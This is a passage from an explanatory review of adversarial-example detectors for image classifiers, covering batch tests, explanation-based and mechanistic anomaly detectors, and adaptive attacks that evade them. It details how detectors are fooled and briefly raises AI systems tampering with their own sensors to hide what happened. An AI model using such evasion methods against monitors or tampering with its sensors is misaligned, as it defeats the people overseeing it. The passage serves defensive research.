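Some newer detectors test whether a batch of inputs, taken together, looks like clean data. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones. Earlier tests of this type mainly compared average activations. Zhou and colleagues found that perturbed inputs can change how widely the activations spread without changing the average much, so USAD compares two other properties.

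USAD compares a new batch of inputs with a clean set on two properties of their activations, spread and stability. To calculate spread, it measures the similarity of each pair of inputs' activations on a scale from near 0 (far apart) to 1 (identical), then subtracts the set's average similarity from 1. It then squares the difference between the two sets' spreads, so spreads of 0.3 and 0.6 give 0.09. To compare stability, it adds random noise to each input several times, records how the activations vary, and compares the pattern of variation in the two sets. It combines the spread and stability results into one score, giving less weight to information that they share.

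The threshold comes from a permutation test. USAD mixes the clean reference inputs with the new ones, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the score. It repeats this many times and flags the batch if the real score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. This guarantees at most a 5% chance of flagging a clean batch, if clean inputs in use resemble the reference set. The test doesn't require examples of attacks.

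Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. When every input was perturbed, batches of ten were enough for USAD to detect the attack every time, while an earlier test based on averages succeeded 29% of the time. Clean inputs in the batch made the task harder:

| Perturbed inputs in a batch of 50 | Batches flagged by USAD | Batches flagged using spread alone |
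|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 77.8% |
| 0 | 3.8% | 6.0% |

In the earlier example of a million inputs, one in 1,000 was perturbed. If the perturbed inputs were scattered at random, about 95% of batches of 50 would contain none, and nearly all the others would contain one. USAD would probably miss most of the batches that contained one, since it missed 65% of batches that contained ten. It would also wrongly flag up to about 1,000 of the 20,000 batches. A test like this is better suited to catching an attacker who sends many perturbed inputs in a short time.

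USAD monitors batches of inputs rather than filtering individual ones. Zhou and colleagues say it can trigger closer inspection and complement detectors that judge one input at a time. They show how to rank the inputs in a flagged batch by how much each contributes to the score, but the guarantee applies only to the batch as a whole.

### What users can learn from a flag

A flag from Metzen and colleagues' detector means that the input's activations resemble those of attacked images in the detector's training data. The detector is itself a neural network, and its output includes no further explanation. Metzen and colleagues suggest that studying the detector might help researchers understand adversarial examples, but they leave this to future work.

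A distance score is easier to split into contributions from each unit. In the two-unit example, 16 of the 16.25 points came from the second unit, whose activation was 4 when clean pictures average 2. This explains the flag exactly, but it helps a user only if somebody knows what the second unit responds to. It also isn't specific to dogs, because the second unit has the same average for cats. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found something similar in real networks, where a version of the score that ignored the classes detected adversarial examples about as well as the original. A user who takes the flag to mean "unusual for a dog" may be reading too much into it.

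Miller and colleagues' detector can report that the network chose "dog" although its hidden-layer activations look more like those for a cat. A radiologist who received a similar message could check the scan for both diagnoses. But the message doesn't identify what in the image caused the disagreement. A flag can also point to an ordinary mistake rather than an attack. At a setting that flagged 12.2% of all clean test images, the detector flagged 19.3% of the clean images that the network had misclassified, so it missed about four-fifths of those mistakes.

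Feature squeezing flags a picture if the network's answer changes when the picture has fewer shades or softer edges. This is perhaps the most understandable of the detectors' reasons, and a user can look at both copies and confirm that they show the same thing. The change reveals a weakness in the decision but doesn't establish that anyone tampered with the picture. Feature squeezing may also flag a clean tissue image that the network classifies correctly by using a faint pattern that rounding erases.

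## Can explanations themselves reveal a perturbed input?

A detector can also examine the explanation of a decision. When a network labels a perturbed image of a cat "dog", an attribution map for that label has to assign importance to pixels that show no dog, so it may look different from the maps for real images of dogs. Detectors based on this idea need an explanation of every decision before they can filter any inputs, which reverses the order of "filter, then explain".

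Most detectors that use explanations compute an attribution map for the label the network chose, reduce the map to a few numbers, and flag the input if those numbers are unusual. The numbers may measure how widely the pixel scores spread, how badly a program trained on maps of clean inputs reproduces the new map, or how much the map changes when the detector adds random noise to the input.

None of these measures would reveal the attack on the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, because its gradient map is the same for every picture and random noise changes its score by an amount that depends only on the noise and the weights. Explanation-based detectors therefore rely on deep networks behaving differently near perturbed inputs than near clean ones, and researchers have had to find out by experiment how their behavior differs.

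### The spread of a map

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, used leave-one-out attribution, which blacks out one pixel at a time:

score of pixel i = probability of the chosen label − probability of that label with pixel i set to zero

Yang and colleagues noticed that these scores are more widely spread for adversarial images than for clean ones. They measured the spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. An image whose middle half of scores runs from −0.02 to 0.03 has a range of 0.05, which makes it more suspicious than one whose middle half runs from −0.001 to 0.002, a range of 0.003. They conjecture that attacks push images into unstable regions near a decision boundary.

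This measure works less well when the attack makes the network confident in a wrong answer. The full detector therefore also computes attributions for neurons in the middle layers, which still show signs of uncertainty, and is trained on example attacks to weigh the spreads. Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 using Carlini-Wagner images of varying confidence. Its AUC was 0.840, compared with 0.620 to 0.649 for three earlier detectors. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected 42% of these images.

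They also tried an attack that lowers the spread while changing the label. Against a simple version of the detector, which used only the output layer, the attack fooled both the network and the detector on 93% of images. Against the full version, it fooled both on 36%, and the successful perturbations were more than three times as large as those needed without a detector. The detector is slow because it runs the network once for every input feature, and even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 features.

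Whether an explanation reveals a perturbed input depends on the attribution method. *SoK*, a review of explanation methods in computer security (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), found that plain gradient maps differed in spread between clean and adversarial images, but found no statistically significant difference with integrated gradients.

### Other ways to measure a map

Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, trained standard classifiers to recognize adversarial images from their attribution scores, which they computed with a combination of SHAP and integrated gradients. They used 10,000 pairs of clean and perturbed ImageNet photographs and kept a fifth for testing. In one pair, the network classified the original as an African elephant with 99.00% confidence and the perturbed copy as a ping-pong ball with 99.21% confidence. The scores were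 generally smaller for the adversarial images, and Saito and Wang suggest that a network cannot provide enough "evidence" for such decisions. But all the perturbations, in both training and testing, came from variants of one attack, the basic iterative method, which repeats small fast-gradient steps.

The detector in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* scores neurons instead of pixels. For CIFAR-10, it computes a SHAP value for each of 64 neurons in a late layer and each of the ten classes. A second neural network learns to use these 640 values to tell clean inputs from adversarial ones. In one example, where an attack made the classifier mistake a car for a cat, the SHAP values still showed two of the five bands typical of cars, along with part of the pattern typical of cats. The paper speculates that the surviving bands represent robust features and the lost ones non-robust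 features. The detector did about as well on kinds of attack left out of its training as on those included, but the paper leaves tests against adaptive attacks to future work.

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, trained a detector without using any attacks. For each digit in MNIST, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on the gradient maps of clean images. Each autoencoder compresses a map of 784 numbers into 64, and learns to rebuild the usual maps for its digit but rebuilds strange ones badly. If a network labels an image "3" but the autoencoder for 3 rebuilds the image's map poorly, the detector flags the image. Ko and Lim tested the method only on handwritten digits.

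Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, used noise as a probe. Their detector adds random noise to an input and measures two changes:

δ₁ = the sum of the absolute changes in the logits

δ₂ = the sum of the absolute changes in the integrated gradients map

The method flags an input if either change falls outside the normal range for clean images. The thresholds come from clean images alone, but Bhusal and colleagues chose the noise level that worked best for detecting adversarial images, so the method depends partly on known attacks.

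The two changes carry some of the same information. For a network with a single layer, Bhusal and colleagues derive that δ₂ is roughly proportional to the change in the score, so the map adds almost nothing to the score. Results varied in deeper networks. On ImageNet, the two measures together did much better than either alone, but with one CIFAR-10 network, the map alone did almost as well as the two together.

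| Detector | What makes an input suspicious | Needs examples of attacks? | Main result against fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Widely spread scores | Yes | Over 95% caught for most of six attacks, at 10% false positives (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100) |
| Saito and Wang | Scores like those of attacked images | Yes | 99.81% accuracy for untargeted attacks and up to 99.87% for targeted ones (ImageNet) |
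| *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* | Late-layer scores like those of attacked images | Yes | AUC of 0.966 (CIFAR-10) and 0.967 (MNIST) |
| Ko and Lim | A map that the autoencoder can't rebuild | No | AUC of 0.958 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.994 for projected gradient descent (MNIST) |
| Bhusal and colleagues | An unusual response to noise | Only to choose the noise level | Average AUC from 0.79 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet |

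### No common sign of an attack

Studies of these detectors reached conflicting results about what an adversarial explanation looks like. Yang and colleagues found attribution scores that were more spread out, which normally means that more of them are far from zero, whereas Saito and Wang found scores closer to zero. The two studies used different networks, attacks and attribution methods, any of which could account for the difference.

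In Bhusal and colleagues' tests, adversarial images responded more strongly to added noise than clean ones did on MNIST, but less strongly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They argue that this is because clean color photographs tend to lie near a decision boundary, where noise has a large effect, while attacks push images far beyond it. A rule that treated an unstable explanation as a sign of attack would therefore work on MNIST's digits but fail on photographs.

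Small differences between attacks also affect detection. Projected gradient descent differs from the basic iterative method mainly in that it starts from a random point near the image. With the same budget of 8/255 and the same ImageNet network, the detector had an AUC of 0.97 for projected gradient descent but 0.37, which is worse than guessing, for the basic iterative method. The number of steps also differed, with 40 for projected gradient descent and 10 for the basic iterative method. On CIFAR-10, the AUC for perturbations with a small L2 distance was only 0.59.

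Bhusal and colleagues also tested a simplified version of Yang and colleagues' detector. It omitted the middle layers and the training on attacks, and used integrated gradients instead of leave-one-out scores. Its average AUC was 0.51 on one CIFAR-10 network and 0.61 on another. The simplified version differs from the original in too many ways to refute it, but the result suggests that the spread of a map is not by itself a reliable sign of a perturbed input.

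The AUC of Bhusal and colleagues' detector fell from 0.98 to 0.69 when an attacker adjusted the perturbation so that both the logits and the explanation map resembled those of the clean image. The attack still changed the label every time, but it took about 28 seconds per image instead of less than a tenth of a second. The extra time would slow down an attacker who needed thousands of images, but would hardly matter for a single forged scan.

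### "Attacks Meet Interpretability"

The detectors above look for statistical oddities in a map. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced AmI, a detector for face recognition designed to check whether a decision depends on anything a person could recognize. They reasoned that a network identifies people in clean photographs by their eyes, noses and mouths, but must use something else when an invisible perturbation makes it mistake the actress Isla Fisher for the actor A.J. Buckley.

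To find the neurons that represent a nose, for example, Tao and colleagues

1. replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed more than the median for their layer,
2. pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons changed no more than the median, and
3. kept the neurons that appeared on both lists.

They found the neurons for the mouth and each eye in the same way, using ten photographs. They then made a copy of the network that strengthens the neurons found this way and weakens others. If the copy and the original identify different people in a photograph, AmI flags it.

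Tao and colleagues reported that AmI caught 94% of adversarial photographs on average across seven kinds of attack, with a false-positive rate of 9.91%. In the same tests, feature squeezing caught 55% with a false-positive rate of 23.32%. When they left out the neurons for the nose, AmI's detection rate hardly changed, but its false-positive rate rose to 27.41%, which suggests that the network needed those neurons to recognize people in clean photographs.

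The full abstract of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) is "No." Carlini made adversarial photographs that the original network misclassified with high confidence, without taking AmI into account. If AmI flagged one, Carlini picked another wrong person at random as the target and tried again. Every photograph eventually evaded AmI, after a median of 25 attempts, even though AmI flags about one in ten clean photographs.

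The two results are more compatible than they look. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that about 2.7% got past AmI and that AmI caught about 97%, close to the rate Tao and colleagues reported. But an attacker who can test photographs on a copy of the detector needs to submit only the one that passes. A high detection rate over single attempts therefore offers little protection against someone who can keep trying, even if they have no method for fooling the detector.

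Carlini also objected that the original paper made no specific claim about which attacks AmI could withstand. AmI's creators told Carlini privately that they had meant attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, a third of the budget used in almost all earlier work.

### What remained in 2025

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, tried to reproduce AmI's original results and found that they depended on a setting called β. AmI strengthens a chosen neuron by multiplying its activation by

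1.15 + 1 − e^(−z/β)

where z is how far the activation lies above the minimum, in standard deviations. The published value of β is 60. For a neuron with z = 3, this multiplies the activation by about 1.20, whereas a β of 5 would multiply it by about 1.60. With the published value, the detection rates were far below those that Tao and colleagues had reported. Ma and Ye could match the reported rates only by choosing a different β for most of the attacks:

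| Attack | Reported detection rate | Rate with β = 60 | β needed to match the report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visible patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Visible patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Printed glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Printed glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 61% | 14 |

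A defender can't choose β in this way, because nobody knows in advance which attack will come.

Ma and Ye also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 6,705 photographs. With β set to 5, AmI caught all 1,320 photographs that had fooled the network, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the network still labeled correctly. Its perfect detection rate means very little when it flagged more than nine in ten of all the photographs. Ma and Ye still consider the idea promising, and call for tests that count false positives as well as missed attacks. Their results also varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network, though they compared only a handful of photographs.

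The only observation from AmI that still holds is that a network's outputs on perturbed photographs are often more sensitive to changes inside the network than its outputs on clean ones. Nobody has shown that this sensitivity indicates whether the network used a person's nose in its decision.

### Removing parts of the network

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) looks for the causes of a decision by removing one filter at a time from the network's last convolutional layer and recording how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If removing a filter lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.84, that filter scores 0.06. An input's filter scores should resemble those of a typical image of the same class. For ImageNet, CausAdv compares the input's scores with those of one typical image per class and flags the input if the predicted class is not among the five closest matches.

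CausAdv detected between 66% and 100% of attacked ImageNet photographs, depending on the attack, but flagged 29.82% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, where it used a simpler comparison, it detected between 70% and 88% and flagged 10.14% of clean images.

These rates include images on which the attack failed. On CIFAR-10, the targeted attacks produced the chosen label for fewer than 10% of images, yet CausAdv flagged 84% to 88% of all the altered images. Most of the images it flagged had therefore been altered without receiving the label the attacker wanted.

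The 100% figure is for the basic iterative method. After this attack, removing a single filter from the ImageNet network never lowered the probability of the chosen label. Debbi concludes that the adversarial images have no causal features. The network may instead have been so confident that no single filter made a measurable difference. Plain gradients can miss a cause in the same way. A missing score may be a good warning sign, but it would be wrong to tell a user that nothing in the network caused the decision.

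### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, has proposed a more general approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. The goal is to flag outputs that a network produced for unusual internal reasons, even if both the input and output look normal.

The center was mainly concerned with AI systems that might tamper with their own sensors. A security camera normally shows a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there. If someone steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the image stays the same but the reason for it changes. A detector would start from an explanation of how the network produces its outputs on trusted inputs, then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new output.

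The approach can be applied to the earlier cat picture, whose score of +0.6 came partly from visible features and partly from patterns that nobody can see. Suppose that a typical dog has the opposite values and that an attack changes only the invisible patterns:

| Picture | Visible features | Invisible patterns | Total score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trusted cat | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Trusted dog | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
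| Perturbed cat | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The total of −0.4 is ordinary for a dog. But both parts of the total point to the same animal in the trusted pictures and not in the perturbed cat, so the usual explanation fails for the cat.

This example also suggests why a simpler detector might do just as well. Someone who knew nothing about the roles of the two numbers could plot them and see that the perturbed cat lies far from both trusted pictures. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, compared mechanistic methods with simple baselines that use only a network's activations, and found that the mechanistic methods were not consistently better. It also found adversarial images easy to detect, but did not test whether an attacker could fool the detectors, so this result is comparable to the good results that other detectors achieve against fixed attacks.

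A mechanistic detector would still accept the real dog because it treats whatever a network does on trusted inputs as normal, including its use of non-robust features.

### A reason or only another score?

A detector that starts from an explanation usually discards the parts that could help a person understand why it flagged an input. For example, shuffling all the pixels in a map would turn it into static without changing the interquartile range of its scores. A user learns that the scores were unusually spread out, but not where they were high or what the network responded to there.

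Some detectors also pass the scores to a second model that needs explaining. Saito and Wang's most accurate version uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the SHAP detector uses a neural network. Ko and Lim's method could show a user where a map differs from its reconstruction, but the differences would be in the network's sensitivity to each pixel, which is hard to relate to the shape of a digit.

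AmI was designed to give a reason that people could understand. A security guard who read "The network did not recognize this person by the eyes, nose or mouth" would know to look at the face again. But AmI detects only that two versions of a network give different labels. With β set to 5, it would have given this reason for 92% of the attacked photographs that the network had labeled correctly.

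CausAdv can show on a heat map which parts of a picture activate the filters most important for the predicted class. In Debbi's examples, the maps highlight relevant parts of the object in clean pictures but nothing meaningful in adversarial ones. A reviewer could use such maps to sort real attacks from the many false alarms, but Debbi shows selected pictures and doesn't test whether people can do this. For *SoK*, Bhusal and colleagues asked security experts about several uses of explanation methods. For adversarial images, the experts rated the explanations low both for agreement with expert knowledge and for usefulness in deciding what to do.

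Mechanistic anomaly detection comes closer to giving a reason, because a flag means that the usual explanation doesn't account for the output. However, the flag doesn't identify the actual reason for the output. The Alignment Research Center also doesn't require the explanation to be understandable to people, since a computer can check it. Such a detector could therefore work well but give the user only a score.

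Using explanations to filter inputs also makes the explanations harder to judge. If a detector rejects every input with an unusual explanation map, the remaining maps will look normal because of that selection. An auditor who saw only those maps might conclude that the network's decisions are easy to explain, even if the maps were no more faithful than before. The remaining maps could also include some that an attacker had made to look normal.

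## Do the filters still work against an attacker who knows about them?

Most published detection rates come from fixed attacks. When researchers repeated the tests with adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account, the attacks got past nearly every detector, usually with perturbations that people still couldn't see. Training a detector on adaptive attacks helps, but one such detector from 2026 missed more than half of them in its developers' own tests.

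### Why fixed attacks are a weak test

A fixed attack gives the detector one altered copy of each image, but an attacker who knows about the detector can choose among all the altered copies within the budget. If the attacker may move each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph up or down by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, each value has up to 17 options, and the number of possible copies has about 3,780 digits.

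The detection rate against a fixed attack A is the share of images x for which

s(A(x)) > t

The worst-case detection rate is the share of images for which

s(x′) > t for every misclassified x′ within the budget

The second rate can be zero when the first is close to 100%. This happens when the detector responds to a by-product of particular attacks rather than to something all adversarial examples share. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the network's logits change. It looks for unusual confidence and for labels that noise easily changes, both by-products of standard attacks. Its creators claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial examples that the network classified with about the same confidence and stability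 as ordinary photographs. These fooled the network every time, and the detector caught none of them.

Sometimes a detector relies on a quirk of the dataset. The edges of MNIST images are almost always pure black, and typical attacks brighten them slightly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that one detector succeeded because of these edge pixels. When they repeated the test on CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

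*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses, says that a defense must stop non-adaptive attacks but describes testing against them as "of very limited utility". Researchers have adapted existing attacks only to existing defenses, so these attacks may fail against a new defense even if that defense is weak.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense has been completely specified. If the defender then changes the defense, the attacker can design a new attack. The paper also recommends judging a defense on each image by the attack that works best on that image. Suppose two attacks each get past a detector on a different half of the images. Each attack alone suggests a detection rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both will succeed on every image.

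### Three levels of attacker knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector, and so uses a fixed attack.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the classifier, the detector and all their internal settings.

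To simulate an attacker with limited knowledge, the testers train a substitute detector on separate data, attack it, and check whether the resulting inputs also fool the real detector. This test is informative only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds. An attacker doesn't need a substitute if the attack works without any knowledge of the detector, and limited knowledge won't be enough if full knowledge isn't.

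A defense that depends on secrecy stops working once someone leaks, steals or reconstructs the secret. The perfect-knowledge test measures how much protection remains after that, so it is useful even though few companies publish their detectors.

### Ten detectors from seven papers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Five made the classifier no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. Six of the ten were also much less effective than their creators believed against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them.

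One defense added an extra output class to the network and trained the network to put adversarial examples there. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks that did not adapt to it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time. The average L2 distance between the original and adversarial images was 2.26 with the defense, about 10% more than the 2.05 without it.

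The same design did badly on CIFAR-10 even against fixed attacks. To catch 70% of adversarial images, it wrongly flagged 40% of clean ones. Its creators had not claimed it would work on such images.

Carlini and Wagner also rebuilt Metzen and colleagues' detector, which reads activations inside the classifier. Their copy caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of fixed Carlini-Wagner attacks, with a false-positive rate of 28%. They found the copy difficult to train, so a better one might have scored higher. An adaptive attack defeated the copy completely. The altered photographs' average distance from the originals rose by about a third, from 0.169 to 0.227, but they still looked identical to them.

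The most resistant detector used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in the network. It runs each image through the network many times with different units switched off, and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. It caught 75% of fixed attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner first adapted their attack to the detector, it still caught 60% of attempts. They then investigated why the attack had failed and designed another, which succeeded 98% of the time. Testing only the first adaptive attack would have made the detector look like a fairly good defense.

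The dropout detector made attacks harder. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to change the image about five times as much, although people still couldn't see the change. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

They concluded that no known property inherently separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. This is a problem for explaining a wrong label by saying that the input is anomalous (claim B), because an attacker can remove the anomaly and keep the wrong label.

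### Later re-tests

Almost no defense papers in 2017 included an adaptive attack. By 2018 about a third did, and by 2020 nearly all did. To check whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences. They found stronger attacks on all thirteen, and the researchers behind twelve of the defenses confirmed the results.

Several of the thirteen were detectors. One checked that the network's answer was stable under random noise and that the image was not too far from a decision boundary. The new attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images. Another detector protected a speech recognition system by transcribing the beginning of a recording separately and comparing the result with the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues fooled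 both the system and the detector every time. The typical maximum change to the sound rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps.

One detector remained partly effective. It uses a separate network for each class, each trained on adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues expected it to withstand their attacks. They measured its robust accuracy with detection, the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly when clean and either rejects or classifies correctly under every perturbation up to the allowed size. At a false-positive rate of 5%, their attack reduced this from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another. Longer attacks lowered the figures by only about one more point, so they doubted that the figures could fall much further. But even the better version did worse than ordinary adversarial training, which needs no detector.

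In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues re-tested four newer detectors from major security, computer vision and AI conferences. They set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of clean images, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted and the detector accepted the image.

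| Detector | What it looks for | Success rate in the original tests | Success rate in the re-test, budget 0.01 | Success rate in the re-test, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honeypot | Activations linked to weaknesses planted as bait | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activations like those of known attacks | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement between two related classifiers | At most 9% | 93% | 100% |
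| Steganalysis | Unusual relations between neighboring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

Even when the detectors were set to reject half of all clean images (a 50% false-positive rate), between 62% and 98% of attacks with the larger budget succeeded. The steganalysis result is slightly less direct than the others, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network.

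### How researchers test the tests

A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but an attack can fail either because the detector is strong or because the attack was badly designed. Researchers therefore check failed attacks for signs of bad design.

When an adaptive attack does little better than a fixed one, it may be too weak to test the defense properly. Tramèr and colleagues saw this with a defense that blends each image with others before classifying it. In the defense's original evaluation, accuracy was 63.4% under a fixed attack and about 57% under an adaptive one. A better attack reduced it to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network achieved without the defense.

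Another sign that the attacks in an evaluation were too weak is a classifier that keeps some accuracy even when they can change the image enough to erase its content. One defense was tested on MNIST against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.5, half the range from black to white, and they still failed to reduce its accuracy to zero. Changes of that size can turn every digit into the same gray square, which no classifier could label better than by guessing. The attacks must therefore have missed much more damaging images that the limit allowed.

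Two similar attacks should also give similar results. But in the original tests of the detector that combined noise with distance from the boundary, one version of projected gradient descent succeeded 8.5% of the time and another succeeded 32% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code for these tests left out a standard step.

Attacks on detectors also have a weakness, which Bryniarski and colleagues call "perturbation waste". The attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector with one perturbation of limited size. An attack that does far more than it needs to against one may fail against the other. For example, it may produce an image that the detector rates as very clean but the classifier still labels correctly. A tester who counts this as a success for the detector will overestimate the detector.

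Tramèr and colleagues think no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for a particular defense, because for any given attack, somebody could build a weak defense that happens to stop it.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some developers now train their detectors on adaptive attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats this as a game in which the attacker looks for images that fool both the classifier and the detector, and the defender trains the detector on those images. Other recent detectors deal with visible patches or with attackers who have to send many queries. The table shows results for four detectors, each tested by its own developers.

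| Detector | Attack | Adaptive? | Result | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-guided verifier | L-infinity budget of 8/255 | Yes | 39% to 47% caught | About 5% |
| Signature-guided verifier | L2 budget of 3.0 | Yes | 2.7% caught on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on house numbers, 62% on STL-10 photographs | About 5% |
| GraphRectify | L-infinity budget of 8/255 | Yes | AUC of 0.877, 70.8% accuracy | Not reported |
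| SpaNN | One to four visible patches | No | 86% to 99.8% accuracy | Only as a curve |
| Query-sequence detector | Five attacks that rely on queries | No | 98% to 100% of attack queries caught | 0% on CIFAR-10, 6% on average on ImageNet |
| Query-sequence detector | Attacks that probe the detector first | Yes | No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries | Not reported for this test |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The suspicion score is

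s(x) = 1 − the verifier's probability for the classifier's label

If the classifier chooses "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.15, the score is 0.85. The verifier learns from adversarial examples that target both networks. "Signatures", activation patterns typical of each class, help make these training examples more deceptive.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four older types of detector directly, including one based on Mahalanobis distance. These attacks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for attacks on the verifier. Most of this difference comes from training the verifier on adaptive attacks. In one test on CIFAR-10, leaving out that training raised the attacker's success rate from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures made the verifier more accurate on clean images but worse at detecting attacks.

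In the earlier example, a detector caught 950 of 1,000 perturbed inputs among a million. If every attacker used an adaptive attack, the verifier would catch about 390 at its CIFAR-10 detection rate. The other 610 would be about one in 1,560 accepted inputs, compared with one in 1,000 inputs before filtering.

The poor results for L2 attacks may be partly due to the large budget. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, so a budget of 3.0 allows a much larger overall change. But the verifier had also been trained only on L-infinity attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different kind.

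Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) also developed GraphRectify for owners who replace a classifier and want to keep its detector. It adjusts the new network's activations so that a detector trained on the old network can use them. Its AUC averaged 0.877 across three image collections, three pairs of networks, four attacks and different amounts of training data, compared with an average of 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network.

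GraphRectify's AUC was 0.836 against a one-step attack and 0.912 against a 100-step attack. The longer attack should have been harder to detect, because it has many more chances to find an image that evades the detector. This suggests that the 100-step attack was far from the worst case. The attacks also gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector throughout, which Bryniarski and colleagues identify as a common cause of wasted perturbation. The detector's true worst-case performance is therefore probably lower. Without a false-positive rate, it's also hard to judge how well the detector would work as a filter.

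SpaNN (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) detects visible patches, such as a printed pattern someone holds up to hide from a camera. Byrd Victorica and colleagues note that earlier detectors often relied on a single threshold for unusually strong activations, which an attacker can learn to stay below. SpaNN applies 20 thresholds to an early layer, groups the strongly activated areas at each one, and examines how the groups change between thresholds. Counting only patches that had fooled the system, its accuracy was 86% to 95% for systems that locate objects and 97% to 99.8% for systems that classify whole images.

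The adaptive test covered single patches in one collection of photographs of people. As the attackers put more weight on evading SpaNN, their patches' ability to hide people fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. This result doesn't apply to invisible perturbations, which needn't form a compact area of strong activation.

The fourth detector examines a sequence of queries. Attackers who can't see inside a network often send it many slightly different versions of one image and watch how its answers change. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that finds groups of similar queries, then tests whether the network's scores for those queries depend on earlier ones. Frames from a security camera may look alike, but their scores don't usually show the steady drift that an attacker's search produces.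 On ImageNet, the new detector had an average false-positive rate of 6%, compared with 42% for an older one that checked only for similarity.

The 6% is hard to interpret because the paper defines the rate in two ways, as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. The adaptive test was also small, with 20 images from each dataset, and it covered only the check for similar queries. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

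The developers' adaptive tests are better evidence than tests with fixed attacks. But nearly all of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues weakened had also passed their developers' adaptive tests.

### The best case for filters

The evidence for filters is stronger when attackers have limited access. On average, the query-sequence detector recognized an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, while the two attacks used in its adaptive test normally need at least 20,000. A company that runs its classifier on its own servers could therefore block the sender long before the attack succeeded. The detector doesn't stop attackers who develop an adversarial example on their own copy of a network and submit only the finished image.

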